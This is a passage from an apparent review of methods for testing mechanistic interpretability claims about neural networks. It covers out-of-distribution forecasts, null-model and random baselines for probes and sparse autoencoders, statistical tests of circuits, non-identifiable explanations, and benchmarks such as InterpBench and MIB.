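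They first trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets, using 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. One test set contained new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, another contained new patterns, and a third had deeper nesting. The original models were perfect on familiar patterns, nearly perfect on new ones and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

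Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second attention layer, which finds the most recent unmatched opening bracket. They reduced its keys and queries to the few dimensions that captured the most variation across 1,000 training strings. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns but differed considerably on new ones, where the original was still nearly always right. Anyone who trusted the simplified model would have predicted failures that didn't happen. Sorting the keys and queries into clusters caused the same problem.

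Another simplification, which gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position, closely matched the original on both familiar and new patterns. On deeper nesting it erred in the opposite direction by doing slightly better than the original, so anyone relying on it would have missed some real failures.

The strings with familiar patterns were new to the models, so the four-dimensional version would have passed an ordinary held-out test. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified activations preserve coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lose finer distinctions that the model needs on harder strings. Using a wider range of strings to choose the dimensions might help, but a feature that matters for generalisation can still account for little of the variation.

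They found a similar gap in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplifying one attention head at a time changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The gap was largest for a head that seemed to copy earlier words. Simplifying it to 16 dimensions left 75% of the predictions for repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. Deeper nesting in Java caused no noticeable gap, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. All of these models were small by current standards, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger gaps.

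### Forecasting which rule a network has learned

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's activity on familiar inputs reveals which rule it will follow on unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses, using only strings on which two rules agree. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires every closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one, so only the counting rule accepts "())(".

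Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On 1,000 strings where the counting and nesting rules disagree, 66 networks always followed the counting rule, 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time, and 18 judged each string by its first symbol. The rest fell in between. These differences were almost undetectable from the networks' answers to familiar strings.

Li and colleagues looked for the differences in the attention heads. At the end of a string, some heads cleanly separated the positions where more parentheses had closed than opened from all other positions. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings, and predicted that a network with such a head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the rule on most of the new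 strings. Of the networks that did so, 68% had a hierarchical head.

These percentages describe the same networks the team studied. For a held-out test, the team ranked unseen networks by how likely they were to follow the nesting rule. The score below, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen network that follows the rule ranks above one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Basis of the forecast | Randomly chosen unseen networks | Networks with unseen training settings |
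|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The last row is a forecast made without looking inside the networks, using only the number of layers, the number of heads and the strength of weight decay, which penalises large weights. It did much better than the other forecasts when the unseen networks had familiar settings, partly because the one-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. Those networks never had hierarchical heads either, which also made the task easier for the forecast based on hierarchical heads. When the team held out every network with a particular depth and weight decay, the forecast from settings fell almost to chance, and looking inside the networks became useful.

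The middle row weakens the case for the specific interpretation. The attention statistics (including the largest attention weight and the average position attended to) don't rely on the idea of nesting, yet they predicted the rule at least as well as the hierarchical heads did. So attention on familiar strings contains information about the rule, but a researcher could have used it without recognising hierarchical heads.

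A second experiment used 79 language models that turn statements into questions. In the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. Li and colleagues predicted that models with a head attending to the main auxiliary would move that one in new sentences, and 76% of the models with such a head did. Judging from the published figures, about two thirds of all the models did the same, so predicting it for every model would have been right nearly as often. The held-out AUROC was 0.76.

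Both experiments needed many networks whose behaviour on the new inputs was already known. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be possible for real-world models, and that individual heads may be less informative in larger models.

### A pattern can predict a rule without supporting it

To test whether the networks relied on hierarchical attention, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. They then compared the effect of this ablation across two kinds of hierarchical head, classified by their behaviour on the new strings. Violation-detecting heads attend to positions where more parentheses have closed than opened. Sign-matching heads attend to those positions only if the string also ends with more closed than opened, and otherwise attend to the other positions. The ablation made nesting behaviour less common in networks with violation-detecting heads,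 as expected, but more common in networks with sign-matching heads. The presence of sign-matching heads therefore predicted the nesting rule even though their attention interfered with it. Ablating one head at a time and substituting average attention patterns gave the same result.

The reversal depends on classifying heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When the team classified them by their behaviour on familiar strings, as it did for the forecasts, ablating either kind tended to reduce nesting behaviour. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings switched to detecting violations on the new ones, which may explain some of the difference. The language models are a simpler example of how heads can predict a model's behaviour even when the model does not rely on them. Ablating the heads that attended to the main auxiliary changed the models' behaviour on new sentences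 by less than one percentage point on average.

A head's presence can predict that a model follows a rule, even if the head doesn't implement that rule, when the same training process tends to produce both the head and the rule. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads could be side effects of learning the nesting rule, or could malfunction on new strings. Backup mechanisms might also hide a head's contribution. Ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. Its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24), so a component that looks unimportant on the discovery set may matter a great deal on other inputs.

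### Causal variables as predictors

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the parts a model relies on are the best guide to its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They tried to predict whether each answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, was correct.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, starts from an algorithm that explains the model's correct answers on familiar prompts. For the indirect object task, the algorithm has a variable that records whether the answer is the first or the second name. The researchers find the activity that represents this variable by searching for a subspace that behaves as the algorithm predicts in interchange interventions. To check an answer to a new prompt, they copy that activity from the new prompt into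 several prompts that the model answers correctly. If the model answered the new prompt with the second name, it should then answer each of the other prompts with that prompt's second name. The more consistently this happens, the more likely it is that the answer to the new prompt is correct.

Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's own confidence and with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations to recognise correct answers. They tested five tasks, each with two kinds of distribution shift. The table gives AUROC for one shift per task and shows only the best confidence measure in each case. The accuracy column gives the share of prompts the model answered correctly before and after the shift.

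| Task and shift | Accuracy | Confidence | Probe on the last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Is a price within a range? Different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exams, added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
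| Following an instruction, rephrased prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on 8 of the 10 shifts. On familiar prompts its advantage was much less consistent, and a probe or the model's confidence did better on some tasks. It helped little on the exam questions, probably because the proposed mechanism covered only the multiple-choice format and not the many subjects involved.

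The advantage could come from the method rather than the causal variables. The probes allow a fairer comparison, because Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on different activations. Averaged over all ten shifts, probes on the causal variables scored about 0.78, compared with 0.71 for probes on the last prompt token and 0.68 for probes on activity outside the causal variables. But when the team rephrased the indirect object sentences, the probe on activity outside the causal variables did better than the probe on the causal variables (0.75 against 0.67).

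Some early-layer activity had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables easily whether or not it then answers correctly. A causal role is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for a good forecast. Unlike Li and colleagues' method, theirs needs the model's activity on each new prompt. It can flag a doubtful answer once the model has processed the prompt, but it doesn't predict in advance which kinds of prompt the model will get wrong.

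### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that extends this kind of test to models that solve olympiad mathematics. Given a model that solves a problem correctly, entrants predict whether it will still succeed when the problem changes in specified ways. For each problem, mathematicians write a short program that computes the answer from the numbers in the question, so the organisers can generate new versions with known answers. A solution counts as spurious if the model fails on most of the new versions. The organisers leave out unclear cases, which makes the task somewhat easier than judging every solution.

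The plan was to use 150 problems for development and 30 secret ones for testing. With at least eight models, the secret problems give about 240 test cases. Entrants submit code that runs without internet access, and they may not train on extra labelled examples of the same kinds of change. These rules come close to a proper held-out test, but the sample is small. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.09 for 240 independent cases. If the models tend to have trouble with the same problems, the effective sample size is closer to 30 and the margin is closer to 0.25.

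In a pilot on one 8-billion-parameter model, Štefánik and colleagues reported 58% accuracy for a linear probe and 69% for a classifier based on the model's uncertainty, where guessing would score 50%. The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website listed an entry deadline of 25 October 2026 and a workshop on 11 December. Until the organisers publish the final ranking, the pilot and reports from individual entrants are the main evidence.

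One of those reports, *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), shows that an entry doesn't have to identify a reasoning mechanism. The entry it describes uses linear probes to estimate a problem's difficulty, and predicts that solutions to difficult problems are less robust. The probes learn from the length of another model's reasoning, with no examples labelled robust or spurious. In a test planned in advance, changing the model's activations shifted the probes' estimate of difficulty but not the length of the model's reasoning. The entrants also found that the competition's labels depended mainly on one kind of change to the problems, so an entry that scores well might do worse on other kinds.

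### Whether a correct forecast reveals a mechanism

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A predictive claim states what will happen under specified conditions. Benchmarks summarise failures that have already happened, whereas developers could use a predictive explanation to choose which inputs to test before they release a model.

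One example is a neuron that makes a translation model choose the masculine Spanish word for "the" when translating "the doctor". If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could be detecting either the profession or the gender. Repeating the study on similar data would support both readings, although only the first implies that the model is biased. Sentences about female doctors, or about men in other professions, would distinguish the two readings.

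Lee and colleagues graded four families of methods and found that none meets all three standards. They marked attention analysis as failing all three, including prediction. That seems too harsh given Li and colleagues' forecasts from attention patterns. Whether a method is predictive depends partly on how researchers use it.

The main objection to a predictive standard is that prediction doesn't require understanding. Biderman and colleagues point out that someone could predict a model's properties by fitting a curve to earlier training runs without knowing what drives them. They regard prediction as a necessary but not sufficient sign of understanding. The attention statistics and the difficulty probes, for example, are useful predictors but don't identify a mechanism.

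Li and colleagues accept this and defend prediction as a goal in its own right. They compare their work to genetics studies that link traits without establishing how one leads to another. Prediction is enough for some purposes, such as deciding which of several models to deploy, but not for repairing a model. A developer who tried to encourage nesting by strengthening the sign-matching heads would probably have made nesting less common.

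A failed prediction is also ambiguous. The explanation may describe the mechanism correctly and be wrong only about which inputs it applies to, as in the earlier example of a model that uses different circuits to add small and large numbers.

A successful forecast is strong evidence for a mechanism when other plausible accounts would have led to a different prediction. Biderman and colleagues give the example of Charles Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the end of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long. He predicted that there was a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it, and biologists found the moth more than four decades later. Few other explanations of the flower's shape would have led anyone to expect such an unusual animal.

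Researchers can make a forecast about a neural network riskier by predicting how an intervention will change its behaviour on the new inputs, as well as how it will ordinarily behave on them. Suppose someone had claimed that networks follow the nesting rule because of their sign-matching heads. This implies that networks with these heads will tend to reject strings such as "())(", and will reject them less often if researchers disable the heads. The first prediction would have succeeded, but the second would have failed.

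## Whether chance or a rival explanation would pass the same test

A correct prediction is weak evidence for an explanation if the same result would have occurred even if the explanation were wrong. The method may be so flexible that it can produce an explanation for any network, including one that has learned nothing. A rival explanation may also predict the same result.

### Null models

Researchers check for chance findings by running the same method on a null model, where there is nothing to find. If the method scores nearly as well on the null model as on the real network, its score on the real network is little evidence that it found anything.

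An early example comes from image classifiers, where saliency maps highlight the pixels that seem to matter most to a decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. Some types of map changed, as they should, but others, such as guided backpropagation, barely did, even though the classifier could no longer recognise anything. Those maps mostly traced edges, which are in the image whatever the network has learned.

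Probes need a different control because a probe is itself trained, and may learn the answers without relying on what the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a control task in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised which label goes with which word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 95% on real parts of speech and 85% on random ones has a selectivity of only 10 points. Probes with an extra layer of neurons tended to be much less selective than linear probes with similar accuracy on the real labels.

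A control task subtracts what the probe can memorise, but it doesn't show whether the network computed the property or merely passed it on from its input. Comparing the network with a randomised one does show this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making the comparison routine. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions involved. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on noise give about 50 false positives.

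A correction for multiple tests is enough to deal with the salmon. The paper is more concerned with results that look strong compared with guessing and disappear only when compared with a randomised network. It proposes running the whole method on $B$ randomised copies of the network and calculating

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as well as the real network}}{B + 1}$$

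With 100 randomised copies of a network, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. In one experiment, probes were trained to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the layers of BERT, a 2018 language model. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those of probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the randomised networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the word embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer) and remains after passing through random layers.

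A third experiment probed a small Pythia model for the latitude and longitude of places. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. This fell to about 38% by the end of the network when the layers were random, and rose slightly when they were trained. The trained model was clearly ahead of the randomised ones by its final layers, but most of what the probe found there was already in the embeddings. Anyone who compared the probe only with guessing would have attributed all of it to the network's computation.

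### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders can fail the same kind of check. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models.

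One randomised version kept the trained embeddings and another randomised them too. In both, a token still had the same vector each time it appeared, so a feature could fire on one word and receive an accurate description. When Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every occurrence of a token, the scores fell to about chance. Comparing a trained network's scores with a randomised network's therefore discounts the part that comes from detecting recurring words, which requires no learning.

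The features in trained and randomised models differed, but the description scores did not reflect the difference. In trained models, a feature's activity was spread over more distinct tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. In randomised models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth.

A second kind of baseline keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze either the directions that features write to or the directions that determine when they fire, leaving them at random values. In a looser version, the directions that features write to could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Most of the comparisons used Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google,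 with 73,728 features.

The softer version did almost as well as ordinary training. It explained 79% of the variation in activations, compared with 85% for ordinary training, and its descriptions scored 0.88 rather than 0.90. It sometimes did better on a test of whether editing features changes one fact about a city without changing others. But a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so these features were only partly random. With fully frozen directions, the explained variation dropped to about 60% and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. These two measures therefore reflect some learning, but a good score on either can come largely from features that have stayed near random directions.

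Sparse probing is the worst test for distinguishing trained autoencoders from random ones. It picks the single feature that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews. At one setting, an autoencoder with entirely random output directions scored 0.70, the same as a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

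They also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four autoencoder designs on them. Each design explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. The same failure would go unnoticed in a real network, where the true features are unknown.

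### Testing circuits against random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the standards for a circuit into statistical tests. Each test has a null hypothesis, a claim that researchers accept unless the data would be very unlikely if it were true. Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence.** The null hypothesis is that the circuit and the whole model are about equally likely to have the higher score on a random input (a probability within 0.1 of one half).
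- **Independence.** The null hypothesis is that once the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains are unrelated to the scores of the whole model.
- **Minimality.** To learn how much an irrelevant edge matters, the team added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing one of the new edges. The null hypothesis for each original edge is that removing it has a larger effect than removing 90% of these added edges. Rejecting it for any edge means that the circuit contains something unnecessary.

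They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from small transformers compiled from known programs, so their circuits are correct by construction.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
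| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (completing a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test counts only whether the circuit or the model scores higher on each input, not by how much. It therefore rejects a circuit that scores 0.001 below the model on every input but passes one that scores far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest. A circuit also passes the equivalence and independence tests whenever the data are too weak to reject the null hypothesis, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often bad circuits pass this way.

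They therefore added easier tests that compare a circuit with randomly drawn ones. In one, they drew 100 random circuits and counted how many were less faithful than the candidate. The candidate has to beat at least 96 of the 100 for them to conclude with 95% confidence that it beats at least 90% of random circuits. The indirect object and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits were 90% of the size of the whole model, and the induction and docstring circuits passed when the random circuits were 30% of its size.

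The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly every large random circuit lacks something that the task needs. If every edge had a 90% chance of being in a random circuit, a particular set of 100 edges would all be there only about once in 38,000 draws. The comparison accounts for what size alone would achieve, and all four circuits found in trained models are clearly better than that. Even so, the team could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

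For the indirect object and greater-than tasks, replacing the whole model's activity with activity from altered prompts did less damage than replacing only the circuit's activity. This anomaly disappeared with zero ablation, so the damage done by removing a circuit is not a reliable measure of its quality.

### Many explanations of one small network

Random circuits are a weak comparison because nobody chose them to perform well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for the strongest rivals in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation satisfies the criteria.

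Their main example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is true. They ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

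Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when only one is true and 1 when both are true. If we count any activity above 0.25 as "true", the neuron computes "or", but with a threshold of 0.75 it computes "and". Both interpretations fit all the data, and each ambiguous neuron multiplies the number of possible interpretations of the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so perfect interchange intervention accuracy did not establish which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was.

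As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matched mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

How far this carries over to language models is unclear. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that fewer explanations fit more complex behaviour. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should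 explain why it would.

### When any mapping is allowed

The mappings in these experiments were fairly simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that causal abstraction can match almost any network to almost any algorithm if the mapping is unrestricted.

1. Suppose a layer's activity is different for every input. This is usually true even of random networks, because activations are real numbers and rarely coincide. The activity then identifies the input, so a flexible enough mapping can work out the value of any variable from it, whether or not the network ever uses that variable.
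2. Let the mapping rewrite the activity as two blocks of numbers, each of them different for every input, and declare that the first block represents the algorithm's variable.
3. An interchange intervention combines the first block from a source input with the second block from a base input. Unless the source and base are the same, no real input produces this combination. The mapping can therefore translate it back into any activity we like.
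4. The algorithm requires a certain output after the swap. As long as some activity in that layer would make the rest of the network produce that output, we choose it as the translation. There are infinitely many activities to choose from, so each combination can have its own and the mapping stays reversible.
5. Repeating this for every pair makes all the swaps between different inputs succeed.

With 1,000 inputs there are a million ordered pairs, and this construction covers the 999,000 in which the source and base differ. In the other 1,000 they are the same, so passing the test only requires the network's ordinary output to be correct. The argument does not assume that the network computes the variable. Sutter and colleagues also tried this in practice, using flexible mappings to reach 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the indirect object task in randomly initialised language models.

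The usual reply is that researchers must restrict the mapping, typically to a linear one, which can rotate the activations and select some of the resulting directions but cannot look up answers. This restriction blocks the construction above, but it also assumes that networks represent variables linearly, so a linear mapping will miss any variable that a network represents in another way. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because causal abstraction provides no principled way to decide how complex the mapping may be.

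To help set the limit, researchers can fit the same class of mappings to randomised networks and credit an explanation only for how much better it does on the original network. Control tasks serve a similar purpose for probes. Testing on new pairs of inputs would also expose a mapping that had stored the answers, but not one that had learned to perform the task by itself. Neither check guarantees that only one explanation will pass, because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, high accuracy for one explanation doesn't rule out high accuracy for an incompatible one.

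### Sparse autoencoders that disagree

Training a second sparse autoencoder on the same activations can produce a rival explanation. Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed that autoencoders trained this way from different random seeds can learn substantially different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this feature by feature. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and changing only the starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

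On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of them, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable features tended to respond to capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them harmed the reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. An older design of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

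Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable features are different ways of dividing up the same space. For example, north and east cover the same plane on a map as north-east and north-west, though the two pairs share no directions. To test whether this could happen in an autoencoder, the team built artificial data with 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, but the 20 did so only about a quarter of the time.

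In GPT-2, the space spanned by one autoencoder's unstable features fitted the other autoencoders' unstable features nearly as well as its own. This is suggestive, but the space has an effective dimension of about 60% of the full activation space, and a random subspace of that size would already capture about 60% of a typical vector's squared length. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises in this way.

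Stability across seeds also works as a check against chance. When the team trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although descriptions of the features could still score well. A feature can also reappear because of a bias common to all the autoencoders, so stability doesn't prove that the language model uses it. But a feature that appears with only one of 96 seeds is a poor basis for a claim about the model.

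### Is any of the explanations true?

One could build a sceptical argument on these results:

1. Several incompatible explanations pass every test that researchers apply.
2. If they all pass, no evidence can favour one over the others.
3. If no evidence can favour one, none of them is the true explanation.

The evidence for the first premise is strong in tiny networks, but counts such as 45,543 exaggerate the disagreement. A working circuit may still work with a few idle connections added, and an exhaustive search counts both versions. Two sets of features that span the same plane may also be equivalent for many purposes. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different quantities to describe motion but make identical predictions. Other rivals do conflict. For example, one algorithm for XOR checks whether at least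 one input is true and whether both are, while another checks for "only the first" and "only the second". They disagree about whether any part of the network detects that both inputs are true.

The second premise is mistaken because researchers have not applied every possible test. Rival explanations may differ only outside the tested scope. For example, the false hypothesis about the network that compares $1/x_0$ with $1/x_1$ failed only once the tests included negative numbers. A new kind of intervention can also separate rivals. Hu and colleagues describe a case from neuroscience in which mice had to remember a planned movement through a short delay. Activity in a motor area on both sides of the brain predicted the movement. Each side might have maintained the plan independently, or the two might have supported each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered,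 but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the delay ended. So either side could maintain the plan and help to restore the other, which recordings alone would not have revealed.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends different remedies depending on why rival explanations exist. If many predictive models fit the same data, researchers can restrict the kinds of explanation they allow, for instance by limiting the complexity of a probe. If several pathways in the network can each produce the behaviour, they need more varied interventions. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always work, because two pathways can be mirror images of each other and equally simple. Asking fewer of the original questions cannot help, because every explanation that answered them all correctly will also answer any subset correctly.

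The third premise moves from what we can find out to what exists. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings that look and weigh the same. One is magnetised, even though nobody can tell which without a magnet. Similarly, a network may use one algorithm and not another even if no test has yet shown which.

Sometimes the true explanation is missing from the list of rivals, as in the earlier example of a model that runs two identical circuits. "The first copy produces the behaviour" and "the second copy produces the behaviour" both pass a test that runs the named copy alone. But if researchers disable each copy in turn, the behaviour survives both times. This refutes both claims and supports a third, that either copy is sufficient.

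The sceptical argument therefore fails, but passing the current tests still doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that would pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that when several explanations remain consistent with the evidence, researchers should report all of them rather than an arbitrary one. Any of them will do for prediction if they all agree on the inputs of interest, but if two circuits are each sufficient for a behaviour, deleting one will leave the behaviour intact.

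## Testing a method across many models and tasks

A method can explain one network correctly and fail on the next. A claim that the method generalises is about a population of models and tasks, so each model-task pair counts as one observation, however many prompts the researcher runs. One success is therefore weak evidence. Even if the method succeeds on all ten of ten randomly drawn pairs, its failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

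Researchers rarely choose models and tasks at random. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe that papers on circuit-finding methods tend to cover one or two tasks in one or two models, and that repeated work on the same tasks can improve results there without improving them elsewhere. A better sample varies whatever might change the result, such as the model's size, family and training, the kind of task, and the text the method runs on. The text can matter even when the model stays the same. Lee and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder feature for refusal that researchers had identified in chat conversations but that failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

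### Networks with a known circuit

Nobody knows the true circuits of a trained language model, so to check whether a method's answer is right, researchers can build a network whose circuits they know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduces a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs use RASP, a language with two main kinds of operation. Tracr compiles elementwise operations, which change the value at each position separately, into MLPs. It compiles select-aggregate operations, which choose which positions to read and average their values, into attention heads.

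The tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues used to compare types of ablation is a Tracr model that tracks the proportion of "x" characters. Given "xacx", an MLP marks each "x" with a 1 and every other character with a 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. To build the network, the compiler works out which values each variable can take, makes a block for each operation, and assigns the blocks to layers so that each block comes after the ones whose results it uses. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, which has 14 dimensions in this network: 12 for the input, one for the marks and one for the proportion. A circuit-finding method should return the MLP and the head, and leave out the layers that do nothing.

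Compiled networks look very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and none of their features overlap. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained networks by gradient descent to contain a chosen circuit. Their training procedure penalises three kinds of error:

- The network gives the wrong answer on an ordinary input.
- An interchange intervention on a part assigned to the circuit has a different effect from the same swap in the intended algorithm.
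- An interchange intervention on a part outside the circuit changes the answer.

Earlier work used only the first two penalties, which never test the parts outside the circuit. When Gupta and colleagues left out the third, those parts often learned to affect the output. With all three penalties, resampling or mean-ablating those parts had almost no effect on the output. Zero ablation still changed some answers, perhaps because it also removes constant contributions. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, though they also consider zero ablation unreliable.

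The collection has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect object circuit. Their weight distributions are much closer to those of ordinary networks than Tracr's are. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare circuit-finding methods. ACDC, which intervenes on edges and discards those that make little difference, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts. If we pick one score at random from each method, ACDC's is higher about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison on a handful of tasks had found the two methods about equally good, so the larger sample changed the conclusion.

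Subnetwork probing may have been at a disadvantage on the planted networks because it relies on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, and the gradients in these networks were very small. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the gradients could be small because they trained the networks until the networks passed every swap in a validation set. Subnetwork probing might not be at the same disadvantage in ordinary networks with larger gradients.

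### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods on trained language models and on a planted circuit. Its four main tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The trained models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Researchers develop methods on public data and upload their results, which the organisers score on private test questions. In the indirect-object task, the private sentences use names and objects that are not in the public data.

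One track is about finding circuits. The organisers replace activity outside the circuit $C$ with activity from an altered prompt, and measure $m$, the logit difference between the original prompt's answer and the altered prompt's answer. They define faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. Any single circuit reflects an arbitrary choice of size, so each method supplies circuits $C_k$ that contain at most a proportion $k$ of the edges, from 0.1% upwards. The benchmark then combines their scores in two ways:

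$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|dk$$

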